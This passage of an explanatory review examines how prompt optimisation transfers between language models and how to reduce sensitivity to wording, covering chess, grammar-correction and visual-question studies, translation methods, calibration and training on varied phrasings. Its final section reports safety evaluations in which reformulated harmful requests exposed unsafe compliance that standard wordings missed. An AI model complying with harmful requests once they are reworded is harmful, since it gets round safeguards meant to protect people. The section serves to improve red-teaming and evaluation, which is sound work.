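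Two of the six optimisers were GEPA and MIPROv2, and the other four also come with DSPy. COPRO repeatedly rewrites the instruction, guided only by scores. BootstrapFewShot adds solved puzzles to the prompt as demonstrations, and BootstrapRandomSearch tries many random sets of them. SIMBA compares successful and failed attempts, then adds either a written rule or a solved puzzle. Each optimiser ran with its standard settings three times on each of eight models, except that SIMBA could not run on Jev 1.13. The table shows the average percentage of the 559 test puzzles solved.

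| Model | Start | Best optimiser | Worst optimiser | Any significant gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.8 | 5.9 (SIMBA) | 5.0 (MIPROv2, BootstrapRandomSearch) | No |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.3 | 9.3 (GEPA) | 7.7 (COPRO) | Yes |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5 | 10.4 (GEPA) | 8.2 (MIPROv2) | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6 | 12.3 (GEPA) | 10.6 (MIPROv2) | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5 | 16.3 (GEPA) | 14.5 (MIPROv2) | Yes |
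| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3 | 33.9 (SIMBA) | 27.0 (GEPA) | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7 | None above the start | 23.2 (BootstrapFewShot) | No |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.9 | 32.7 (SIMBA) | 28.9 (BootstrapFewShot) | No |

The largest change in the study was an 8.5-point drop in Luna's score with BootstrapFewShot, which raised Flash Lite's score by 6.1 points. The method's demonstrations hurt Luna and Muse Spark most, and these were also the two models that wrote long reasoning before each move. The demonstrations are solved puzzles that show only a position and a move, so they may have discouraged the models from reasoning, although Lesort and colleagues did not test this.

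The optimiser changed the prompt in at least one run in 43 comparisons, and 14 of those comparisons showed a significant gain at the 5% level. Chance would produce about two, so some of the gains are real. But the tests account only for variation between three runs on the same puzzles, and do not show how much results would vary on new ones. COPRO's gain on Jev is significant but amounts to about two puzzles. Flash Lite's gain with SIMBA is about 42 puzzles, which is hard to attribute to the choice of puzzles.

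### Moving the chess prompts

Lesort and colleagues tested transfer by running each model's best prompt on the seven other models. They left out Luna's best prompt, which was the starting one. Of the 49 pairs, 31 showed a gain over the target model's starting score, 16 showed a loss and two showed no change. Jev's prompt improved all seven of its target models, by 0.2 to 3.1 points. Without that prompt, there are 24 gains and 16 losses, which is not far from what chance would produce.

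Jev's prompt raised DeepSeek's score from 14.5% to 17.6%, above the 16.3% average of the best optimiser run directly on DeepSeek. But Flash Lite's prompt hurt five of the seven other models, and the contents of the two prompts suggest why. The averages and their spread imply that Jev's prompt came from GEPA, whose winning prompts were mostly written chess advice. Flash Lite's must have come from one of the three optimisers that scored highest on it, all of which add solved puzzles. Jev also differs from the other models because it picks from a list of legal moves instead of writing text. It cannot break the format or choose an illegal move, so a search on Jev can raise the score only by getting it to choose better moves. Flash Lite gave illegal or unreadable moves 4.9% of the time with the starting prompt. Some of its gain may have come from fixing that, which would do little for a model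 that rarely makes such errors. This explanation is based on only two prompts and might not fit a different pair.

The statistics behind the transfer results are weaker than those behind the gains on the model each prompt was optimised for. Lesort and colleagues chose each prompt by a single run on the same test puzzles, so a prompt that happened to suit those puzzles could look better on several models. They used one-sided tests, which could detect gains but not losses, and did not correct for the number of pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave identical outputs in every run, so they marked any nonzero difference on it as significant. The counts of gains and losses and the few large changes are better evidence than the significance markers.

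Lesort and colleagues also tested whether the optimised puzzle prompts helped with a related task, playing against Stockfish, a very strong chess program. Three of the models played up to ten moves from ten opening positions, and Stockfish measured how much worse each move was than the best available move. The prompts slightly reduced the average error for all three models, but the reductions were not statistically significant. Qwen was checkmated in nine of 30 games instead of 14, and DeepSeek in six instead of nine. With so few games, these differences could be due to chance, and a prompt for finding one winning move might in any case do little for the quiet positions that make up most of a game.

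### Grammar correction

The worst single move comes from a task where the model has to correct a learner's grammar and leave everything else alone. Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, tuned a prompt for each of four models and ran all four prompts on all four models. They scored the results with

$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,PR}{0.25\,P + R}$$

where the precision $P$ is the share of the model's edits that were right and the recall $R$ is the share of the necessary edits that it made. The formula gives more weight to precision, which penalises unnecessary rewriting. The table gives $F_{0.5}$ as a percentage.

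| Prompt | On Qwen3-8B | On GPT-4.1-mini | On Claude Sonnet 4.6 | On Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 50.7 | 55.8 | 57.6 | 55.2 |
| Tuned for Qwen3-8B | 52.3 | 54.9 | 58.5 | 56.7 |
| Tuned for GPT-4.1-mini | 42.2 | 57.4 | 58.0 | 58.2 |
| Tuned for Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.5 | 57.0 | 59.5 | 58.2 |
| Tuned for Gemini 3 Flash | 23.6 | 54.1 | 58.4 | 59.0 |

Every model did best with the prompt tuned for it. Most prompts moved between the three commercial models still helped, and Gemini kept more than three quarters of the gain from its own prompt when it used the one tuned for GPT or Claude. All three commercial models' prompts lowered Qwen's score, and Gemini's cut it from 50.74 to 23.64.

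The prompt caused only part of that fall. Qwen's starting score of 50.74 came from requests with five sentences each, but it was tested on the commercial models' prompts with 15. Models edit less when a request contains more sentences, and this affected Qwen more than the larger models that Karpo and Chernodub examined. The fairer comparison is with the prompts tuned for GPT and Claude, which were also tested with 15 sentences. Gemini's prompt scored about 19 points lower than one of these and 22 lower than the other, so its wording caused much of the fall.

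The two parts of the score, precision and recall, show what went wrong. Gemini had been correcting too much, and its tuned prompt contained a short list of permitted punctuation changes, a list of things to leave alone and an example that needed no edit. On Gemini, these rules raised precision from 56% to 65% but lowered recall from 53% to 42%. Qwen was already correcting too little, making only 30% of the necessary edits with the starting prompt. Gemini's rules against overcorrection reduced that to 7% and hardly changed Qwen's precision.

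These results are single runs on the same development sentences that Karpo and Chernodub had used to choose each prompt from about a hundred candidates. That selection inflates each model's score with its own prompt, so the loss in score from moving a prompt between the commercial models may be smaller than it looks, but selection cannot explain a drop in recall from 30% to 7%.

### Visual questions and general system prompts

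Moved prompts did much better on questions about images. In *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) let the proposer look at the images the task model had got wrong, and it wrote checklists for each kind of question. For charts, the instructions were to read the axis labels, units and legend before comparing values, and for street scenes, to look for small or partly hidden objects.

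Prompts optimised on three other models averaged 71.5%, 72.1% and 73.1% over eight sets of questions when run on Qwen3.5-4B, while Qwen's own prompts averaged 75.0%. All three beat a prompt that TextGrad had optimised directly on Qwen, which averaged 70.3%. On charts, two of them also beat Qwen's own checklist, scoring 83.2% and 84.3% against its 81.4%.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the strategies transfer, and the results support that, but TextGrad was a weak baseline. For questions about text in photographs, its prompt told the model to ignore any text it could not verify by looking, which is a poor instruction for a reading task. DSPy's optimiser averaged 72.0% on the same model, and only one of the three moved prompts clearly beat that. The comparison also leaves out the starting prompt, so it doesn't show how much the moved prompts improved on it. The moved prompts scored below TextGrad's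 in three of 24 results on single sets of questions.

Another way to get a portable prompt is to optimise it for many tasks at once. Lechen Zhang and colleagues introduced an optimiser called SPRIG in 2024 that builds a system prompt from ready-made pieces of general advice and scores it on 47 kinds of task. They reported that one such prompt did about as well as separate prompts optimised for each task, and that it also worked on other families of models. The results on other models are the more important check, because a prompt optimised for 47 tasks cannot gain much from the peculiarities of any one task but could still fit those of the model. The models in the study are now old.

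### Which parts move well

Task instructions seem to transfer between models better than the layout of a prompt's material. The clearest comparison is in *APO-DD* (Takada, Okatsu and colleagues, 2026), which used GEPA on a prompt for sorting group chat messages into the several conversations running at once. The paper divided the prompt into the task instructions and the layout of the chat, such as how messages are grouped and labelled, and optimised each part on Qwen3.5-9B. It made the comparison on four versions of the task, which differed in what the model saw and chose between.

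On Qwen, a new layout raised the average score in all four versions, while new instructions sometimes failed to help. When Takada and colleagues moved the prompts to Gemma 4 12B, the new instructions transferred better than the new layouts. The instructions beat the starting prompt in three versions and were identical to it in the fourth, where the search had found nothing better. The layouts scored below the starting prompt in most versions. The researchers ran each search only once. Some of the layouts had also picked up short pieces of task advice, so the experiment did not completely separate layout from instructions.

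Their study concerns how the model receives its input. Rules about the form of the reply should also transfer poorly, because their benefit depends on how often the model would get the form wrong without them. Suppose a model gives the right category for 90% of the shop's messages but uses the required form only 80% of the time. If the two are independent, it scores 72%, and a prompt that fixes the form gains 18 points. On another model that is right equally often but follows the form 98% of the time, the same fix can gain at most 1.8 points. It may even do harm if the extra rules crowd out something else.

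The new model still needs a format rule if the shop's software depends on it, but the rule shouldn't count as evidence that the prompt makes models better at sorting messages. Before moving a prompt, it is worth measuring its gain on the old model twice, once with the product's strict parser and once with a judge that accepts the right answer in any form. The part of the gain that remains with the judge is more likely to carry over to the new model.

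Task advice can fail too, as Gemini's grammar rules did. "Leave correct phrasing alone" is good general advice for grammar correction, but how strongly a prompt should emphasise it depends on how often the model changes correct phrasing. Advice that supplies missing information, such as the definition of a category, is safer because every model needs it.

### Translating a prompt

A team can have a language model adapt a prompt to the new model instead of reusing it unchanged or starting a new search. *PromptBridge* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this by first learning how good prompts for the old and new models differ.

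1. They take some practice tasks and optimise a prompt for each task on both the source and the target. In each round, a model looks at the task model's answers and scores and proposes a better prompt. The search keeps several separate groups of prompts so that they don't all become alike.
2. GPT-5 reads the resulting pairs of prompts and writes a summary of the systematic differences between them.
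3. For a new task, GPT-5 receives the source prompt and the summary, and rewrites the prompt for the target.

The third step needs no labelled examples of the new task. Suppose the shop has 20 prompts for one model and wants to switch to another. It could optimise prompts for two or three practice tasks on both models. The summary might show that the new model does better when the output format comes at the end, and the shop could then have all 20 prompts rewritten to match. The compute-heavy searches happen only once for each pair of models.

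Wang and colleagues moved prompts from GPT-4o to three other models and tested them on five sets of programming problems. These are the average scores across the five sets, in percent.

| Target model | GPT-4o's prompt unchanged | General rewrite with OpenAI's optimiser | PromptBridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 63.5 | 62.7 | 69.0 |
| o4-mini | 65.1 | 67.8 | 70.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37.2 | 40.6 | 42.6 |

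PromptBridge beat the unchanged prompt in all 15 comparisons and had the best or joint best score among five methods in 12. The summary seems to be an important part of the method. When GPT-5 saw the five best pairs of prompts instead of the summary, Llama solved 3.6% of CodeContests problems with the rewritten prompts, compared with 23.8% with PromptBridge. Wang and colleagues think GPT-5 copied superficial features of the examples.

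It is less clear that the gains come from translation. Wang and colleagues note that the unchanged GPT-4o prompt can also be seen as a default prompt. If nobody had optimised it for GPT-4o, any good rewrite may have brought some of the improvement. The general rewrite partly tests this. On Llama it achieved almost two thirds of PromptBridge's gain, but on o3 it did worse than the unchanged prompt, mostly because of one set of problems.

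Wang and colleagues measure the loss from moving a prompt as its score on the target model minus the score of the best possible prompt for that model. Nobody knows the best possible prompt, so they use the one their own search found. On o4-mini, the prompts from that search averaged 68.0%, less than the translated prompts, so the search had evidently missed better ones. A small measured loss can therefore mean either that a prompt transferred well or that the search on the target model was poor.

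The gains were smaller or absent in some other settings. When only the planning agent in a four-agent program was switched to Llama, the program solved 92.1% of 164 problems with the unchanged prompt and 87.2%, or eight fewer, with the translated one. On a travel-planning test, which was very different from the programming tasks PromptBridge had learned from, the pass rate rose from 0.6% to 2.2%. The paper's headline gains of 27% and 39% on two tests of programming agents are relative increases, not percentage points.

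### New versions of the same model

A little evidence suggests that moving a prompt to a newer version from the same company can be safer than moving it to another company's model. Karpo and Chernodub tuned their prompts on cheaper models and then ran each one on a stronger model from the same family. On 1,312 sentences not used in the tuning, $F_{0.5}$ rose by 4.5 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1.5 for GPT-5.4, and fell by 0.2 for Claude Opus 4.6. None of these prompts failed as badly as Gemini's prompt did on Qwen.

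Updates have broken working prompts, though. In a study published in 2024, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou sent the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version was less likely to follow the instruction to think step by step. The share of programming answers that ran without changes fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had started wrapping its code in formatting marks, although the prompt asked for code alone. The scorer submitted the whole reply as a program, so the marks made even correct code fail. The drop is therefore not evidence that the newer version was worse at programming, but a product that ran the replies directly would still have stopped working.

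Those models are long out of use, and company guides for newer ones now warn about a different problem, that instructions written for an older model's weaknesses can get in the way. Anthropic's advice on double-checking for Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's finding about leaner system prompts for GPT-5.6 are examples. Google's developer guide for Gemini 3, from late 2025, recommended simpler prompts instead of the elaborate ones used to make earlier models reason step by step. It also advised leaving the temperature at its default of 1, because lower values could make the model repeat itself or perform worse. The companies have an interest in presenting their new models as easy to use, and they rarely publish the tests behind such advice. But the advice agrees with the grammar study, where the harmful prompt was also written to correct a fault that the next model didn't have.

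OpenAI's December 2025 guide for GPT-5.2 recommended changing the model first and leaving the prompt alone. The developer then matches the old reasoning setting, runs the usual tests, and edits the prompt only if the results get worse, retesting after each small change. That way, any difference in the first test comes from the model. If the developer changed the model and rewrote the prompt at the same time, a drop of 5 points could come from either.

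The first test on the new version should include both the starting prompt and the optimised one. If the optimised prompt no longer does better, going back to the shorter starting prompt saves tokens. If it still does better, the next step is to remove its rules one at a time, beginning with those added to stop a particular mistake, and see whether the mistake returns.

The limit on reply length also needs checking. If the new version's tokeniser uses more tokens for the same text, a reply that used to fit could be cut off before the answer, and the lower score would look like a problem with the prompt.

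## Reducing the dependence on exact wording

Retesting a prompt after every change reveals damage but does not prevent it. Prompt writers can also try to make results depend less on the wording. The simplest way is to write a clearer prompt. Çelebi and Penczynski found that paraphrasing a full codebook barely changed accuracy. Xie, Liang and colleagues report a similar pattern across 132,000 prompt variants in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*. Higher average performance went with lower variance, partly because scores close to 100% have little room to vary. Technical terms and explicit directions also seemed to make prompts more stable.

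Other remedies change how an optimiser searches, how software combines the answers, or how the model learns.

### Searching for prompts whose paraphrases also work

Most optimisers score a candidate only as written. Wan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Magic Words*, introduce TARE, an optimiser that also tests paraphrases of each candidate. Let $L(p)$ be the error rate of prompt $p$, and let $B(p, \rho)$ be the prompts that a language model judges to mean nearly the same, where $\rho$ sets how far they may stray. TARE looks for

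$$\min_{p}\ \max_{p' \in B(p,\rho)} L(p')$$

which is the prompt whose worst paraphrase makes the fewest errors. The "textual sharpness" of a prompt is how much its error rate rises from its own wording to the worst paraphrase. Suppose one of the shop's prompts scores 90% but drops to 70% with its worst paraphrase, while another scores 86% and drops to 83%. An ordinary search would choose the first prompt and TARE the second.

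With the settings from the paper, TARE runs for 12 rounds and uses three training examples in each.

1. A language model writes three paraphrases of the current prompt, and the program finds the one that does worst on the examples.
2. A proposer model reads the current prompt, this worst paraphrase, both results and a criticism of the paraphrase's answers. It then writes one new prompt.
3. The program tests three paraphrases of the old prompt and three of the new one, and prefers the prompt whose worst paraphrase does better.
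4. It accepts the change only if the new worst paraphrase does at least as well as the previous one on a separate validation set.

The first three steps take 27 answers per round, compared with three for testing only the current prompt, and validation takes more. A variant called ATARE sorts the parts of a prompt into constraints, method and style. It rewords the constraints least because changing them does the most damage, so it tests the most fragile parts of the prompt least.

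The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five task models, with GPT-4o as the proposer.

| Task | Plain step-by-step prompt | TextGrad | TARE | ATARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 84.0 | 87.9 | 90.4 | 91.3 |
| Finding free time in a schedule | 87.4 | 88.7 | 91.0 | 92.2 |
| Tracking swapped objects | 75.0 | 78.0 | 81.4 | 84.6 |
| GSM8K | 84.2 | 86.1 | 87.3 | 87.0 |

TARE matched or beat TextGrad in all 20 combinations of model and task, which is unlikely to be due to chance even though three of the test sets had only 100 examples. Wan and colleagues conclude that their prompts keep their accuracy under paraphrasing, but they report scores only for the final prompts as written, not for paraphrases of them. The results therefore show that TARE finds better prompts, but not whether those prompts are less brittle. A direct test would be to have a different model paraphrase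 the final prompts from TARE and TextGrad, then compare how much accuracy each loses.

The search's estimate of sharpness is also noisy. If every paraphrase were right 90% of the time and the errors were independent, at least one of the nine answers in the first step would be wrong in 61% of rounds. The paraphrases also don't always keep the prompt's meaning. In one of the paper's examples, the paraphrase leaves out the instruction "Think step by step".

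### Combining prompts and correcting the answers

The shop could run several prompts on each message and average the probabilities the model gives each label, instead of looking for one stable prompt. *Mind Your Format* (2024) did this with five templates, and accuracy rose for every model it tested, though using five templates takes five times as many runs as using one. The paper also found that averaging over fewer templates could be unstable, because one poor template could lower the score.

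A majority vote across differently worded prompts can be more accurate than any one of them, but this depends on how accurate each prompt is and whether they fail on the same messages. If three prompts are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If one of the three is right only 30% of the time, the majority is right 73.6% of the time, which is worse than either good prompt alone. Voting also doesn't help if all the prompts fail on the same messages. Running a single prompt several times and taking the majority answer reduces the randomness from sampling, but it doesn't correct errors caused by the wording.

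Correcting label bias requires far less computation. *Batch Calibration* (2023) adapts the correction by Zhao and colleagues, using the average probabilities over a batch of real inputs, which need no labels, instead of the probabilities for an "N/A" input. Dividing by those averages can make the results from two wordings agree, as in this invented example, which gives percentages for "billing", "delivery" and "other".

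| Last line of the prompt | One message | Batch average | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Category:" | 50, 40, 10 | 60, 30, 10 | 26, 42, 32 |
| "Label:" | 35, 55, 10 | 40, 45, 15 | 32, 44, 24 |

The two prompts disagree before the correction, but both choose "delivery" after it. *Batch Calibration* reports consistent gains across ten templates on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. It also reports that reordering the demonstrations had little effect on that test, although a well-designed template still helped.

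The method assumes that the batch has a normal mix of labels. If most of a day's messages really are about billing, the correction will treat part of that majority as bias. The method also needs the label probabilities, which some services don't provide, and it cannot help if the model would have written something other than a label.

### Training on many phrasings

Both of those remedies leave the model as sensitive to wording as before, but training on several phrasings of each task is meant to reduce that sensitivity. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) compared ways of doing this on four models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. The training data covered 48 datasets, each with several human-written templates, and the tests used 11 datasets with tasks the models had not trained on.

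Averages can hide answers that change in opposite directions. Sadrieh measures how much they hide with

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\text{gap between best and worst wording over the whole dataset}}{\text{average gap between best and worst wording on one example}}$$

Averaging over a dataset hides some of the variation that wording causes on single examples. The hidden share is 0 if the same two wordings are best and worst on every example, and it rises towards 1 the more the best and worst wordings depend on the example. In the tests it averaged 54%, and choosing a single wording cannot remove that part of the variation.

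He then looked at what happens when one training step includes several phrasings of the same example. Each phrasing produces a gradient that pushes every weight up or down. In Llama 3.2 1B, at least two phrasings pushed 57% of the weights in opposite directions, and averaging the gradients made the update about a fifth smaller. Five gradients with random signs would conflict on 94% of the weights, so the phrasings agreed far more than unrelated tasks would.

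To reduce the conflict, Sadrieh's method Prompt-TIES first removes the smallest 20% of each phrasing's gradient values. For each weight, it then picks the direction, positive or negative, with the larger total and averages only the gradients in that direction. If four phrasings give a weight gradients of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1, an ordinary average is 0.2, while Prompt-TIES uses 0.3. A second method, Prompt-DARE, instead removes values at random and scales up the rest.

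The table compares training on one phrasing, training on many phrasings in shuffled order, and Prompt-TIES. Scores measure word overlap with the right answer, from 0 to 100. The variance measures how much an example's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, varies across phrasings, excluding examples that the model fails with every phrasing.

| Model | Score: one | Score: many | Score: TIES | Variance: one | Variance: many | Variance: TIES |
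|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 48.1 | 52.2 | 50.0 | 0.149 | 0.114 | 0.067 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 52.1 | 54.8 | 54.1 | 0.133 | 0.124 | 0.056 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8 | 65.8 | 64.3 | 0.036 | 0.031 | 0.026 |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.5 | 59.9 | 55.0 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.034 |

On the two small models, Prompt-TIES roughly halved the variance. It did not do so on the larger models, where Sadrieh trained only a small set of added weights, and on Qwen3 8B it also lowered the average score by almost 5 points compared with shuffled training. Even on Llama 3.2 1B, training on one phrasing per batch gave a higher average (54.0) than Prompt-TIES and a much better score with the worst phrasing (36.9 against 30.4).

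The improvement also depends on how answers are scored. When Sadrieh took the permitted answer with the highest probability as the model's response, Prompt-TIES reduced the variance only from 0.165 to 0.151 on Llama and from 0.064 to 0.063 on Qwen3 0.6B. He argues that this kind of scoring can hide sensitivity, because the ranking of the options may stay the same while the written answer changes. That does not explain the Llama result well, because the maximum variance for answers that are either right or wrong is 0.25, so a variance of 0.165 left plenty of sensitivity to reduce.

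Sadrieh also examined six questions on which the model with shuffled training had been especially unstable. For four of them, Prompt-TIES gave the same answer under all seven phrasings, but one of those answers was wrong. Almost any other model would look steadier on questions picked this way, so the six examples are weak evidence of an improvement.

Two older methods add a second goal to training. PPCL penalises differences between the output probabilities for different phrasings, and CoIN trains the model to give different phrasings of one example similar hidden states. Neither reliably beat training on many phrasings alone. On Liu and Chu's account, bringing the hidden states closer together should make the outputs more alike. When Sadrieh applied CoIN at the end of the prompt on the two small models, the hidden states for phrasings of the same example became much more similar relative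 to those for other examples, but the answers became no more stable. This suggests that this kind of alignment is not enough to stabilise the answers, though it does not refute Liu and Chu's inequality, because his measure compares similarities at one position in the last layer.

*Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026), a companion paper to the thesis, supports training on varied phrasings. Training on varied phrasings, one per batch, raised the score with the worst phrasing from 21.0 to 36.3 on Llama 3.2 1B and from 30.8 to 44.9 on Qwen3 0.6B. Extra training on a single phrasing did not close the gap, so the variety of phrasings matters. The paper favours a schedule of one phrasing per batch, while the thesis generally favours shuffling.

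Neither work came close to solving the problem, since the gap between the best and worst phrasings was still 34 to 57% of the average score in the thesis and 40 to 57% in the paper. Training has to be done only once, whereas an ensemble has to be run for every query, and one training run took six to ten hours on one to four high-end graphics cards. But training requires access to the model's weights, and results from short-answer tasks on models of this size may not carry over to the largest ones.

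### Estimating the range of scores

If sensitivity remains, an evaluation should at least report it. Testing 100 wordings on every question would cost 100 times as much as testing one. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, reduce this cost with PromptEval, which tests each wording on a small share of the questions and predicts the rest. It borrows a model from educational testing:

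$$P(Y_{ij} = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

where $Y_{ij}$ is 1 if wording $i$ gets question $j$ right, $\theta_i$ is the quality of the wording and $\beta_j$ the difficulty of the question.

Suppose the shop wants to compare 100 wordings on 200 messages but can collect only 2,000 of the 20,000 answers. PromptEval spreads them evenly, so that each wording gets 20 messages and each message gets ten wordings. If one wording is right on 16 of its 20 messages and PromptEval's statistical model predicts 77% accuracy on the other 180, its estimated score is $0.1 \times 80 + 0.9 \times 77 = 77.3\%$. The estimates for all the wordings together give the distribution of scores. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest reading the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th as the result for a user who knows little about prompting.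 On MMLU, they could estimate such percentiles accurately for 100 templates with as many answers as two single-template evaluations require.

The percentiles describe only the wordings in the pool, which may differ from what real users write. The formula also assumes that a better wording is better on every question, but Sadrieh found that the best wording often depends on the example. These errors can cancel out in an average, so PromptEval may still estimate the scores well, but its predictions for single questions are less trustworthy.

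### Tuning each model before comparing them

Another proposal is to optimise the prompt separately for each model and then compare the results. Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2025), from SAP and Stanford, tried this in *Optimization before Evaluation* with five anonymous models on three public benchmarks and five of SAP's own tasks. They used TextGrad to improve the instructions, with GPT-4o proposing the changes. These are the results on 300 questions from GSM8K, in percent.

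| Model | Same prompt for all | Prompt tuned for the model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 83.3 | 82.0 |
| B | 85.0 | 89.7 |
| C | 80.7 | 85.7 |
| D | 81.3 | 93.0 |
| E | 81.3 | 88.7 |

Model D moved from a tie for third place to first. To measure such changes across all tasks, Sadjoli and colleagues used Kendall's tau. When there are no ties, tau is the number of pairs of models that keep their order minus the number that swap, divided by the total number of pairs. For five models, a tau of 0.4 means that seven of the ten pairs kept their order. Tau averaged only 0.23 over the eight tasks, and 0.36 on the three public benchmarks when a second optimiser also chose demonstrations.

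Those figures overstate the effect of tuning. With the shared prompt, all five GSM8K scores were within 4.3 points of one another and each had a standard error of about 2 points, so the original order was uncertain. The searches ran only once. The test set for one database task contained all 56 available examples, including some that the optimiser had already used.

Some of the gains came from fixing the answer format. The GSM8K scorer took the last number in a reply as the answer. Model D solved one problem correctly but ended with "91 trees left after 10 years", so the scorer recorded 10 as its answer. The tuned prompt told the model to highlight the answer at the end. A better scorer would have fixed this for every model without tuning.

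Using the same prompt for every model takes little compute and is easy to reproduce, but another reasonable choice of prompt might put a different model first. Tuning the prompt for each model comes closer to what a developer would get in practice. However, the result also depends on luck in the search and on the choice of optimiser, which can suit one model better than another, as the chess study showed. Each search by Sadjoli and colleagues made 24 attempts at a better prompt and checked each on up to 100 validation examples. A search could therefore take about 2,500 answers per model, compared with 300 for the GSM8K test.

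How to compare models depends on who will use the result. A company that will tune its prompt anyway should tune every candidate model's prompt with the same budget and compare the models on fresh examples. A public leaderboard serves people who will write their own prompts, so a range of scores over one shared set of wordings is more useful. Publishing the untuned score next to the tuned one takes little extra work and shows how much of a model's rank comes from prompt tuning.

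### When one prompt misses a behaviour

Testing a model's safety with a single wording can give false reassurance. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) tested five models on the usual wording of harmful requests and on reformulations that kept the intent. The usual wording missed cases of unsafe compliance that the reformulations exposed, at rates of 5 to 13%. The study's check for random variation came out at zero, so chance does not explain these cases. No reformulation was always more dangerous than the others, and for all five models the reformulations together exposed more failures than any single one. Switching to one "hard" wording would therefore not solve the problem, and the paper recommends using about three.

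*Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 refused a benchmark request involving discriminatory language and offered to help address such language instead. However, the model did not consistently refuse related requests generated by the paper's testing tool. This is a single case, chosen to motivate the tool, so it does not show how often such failures occur.

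Tests of dangerous capabilities face a related problem. A single verified success proves that a model can do something, but a model that fails with one prompt may still succeed with another. On SAP's task of extracting data from delivery notes, Model B scored 24.6% with the shared prompt, by far the lowest of the five models, partly because it returned empty values. With its tuned prompt, it scored 73.1%, the second highest. In a test for a dangerous capability, the first result would have been badly misleading. Testers who want to rule out a capability therefore need to search seriously for a prompt that reveals it, and even if they find none, they have only shown that the capability is less likely.

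Two figures are useful for assessing a model's conduct. One is how often a behaviour occurs across the wordings people use, and the other is how many requests trigger it under at least one wording. The second figure grows with the number of wordings, so two tests are comparable on it only if they used the same number. It also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe replies and its mistakes are independent, ten wordings will produce at least one false alarm on almost 10% of requests. People should therefore read the replies behind each new failure before counting it.
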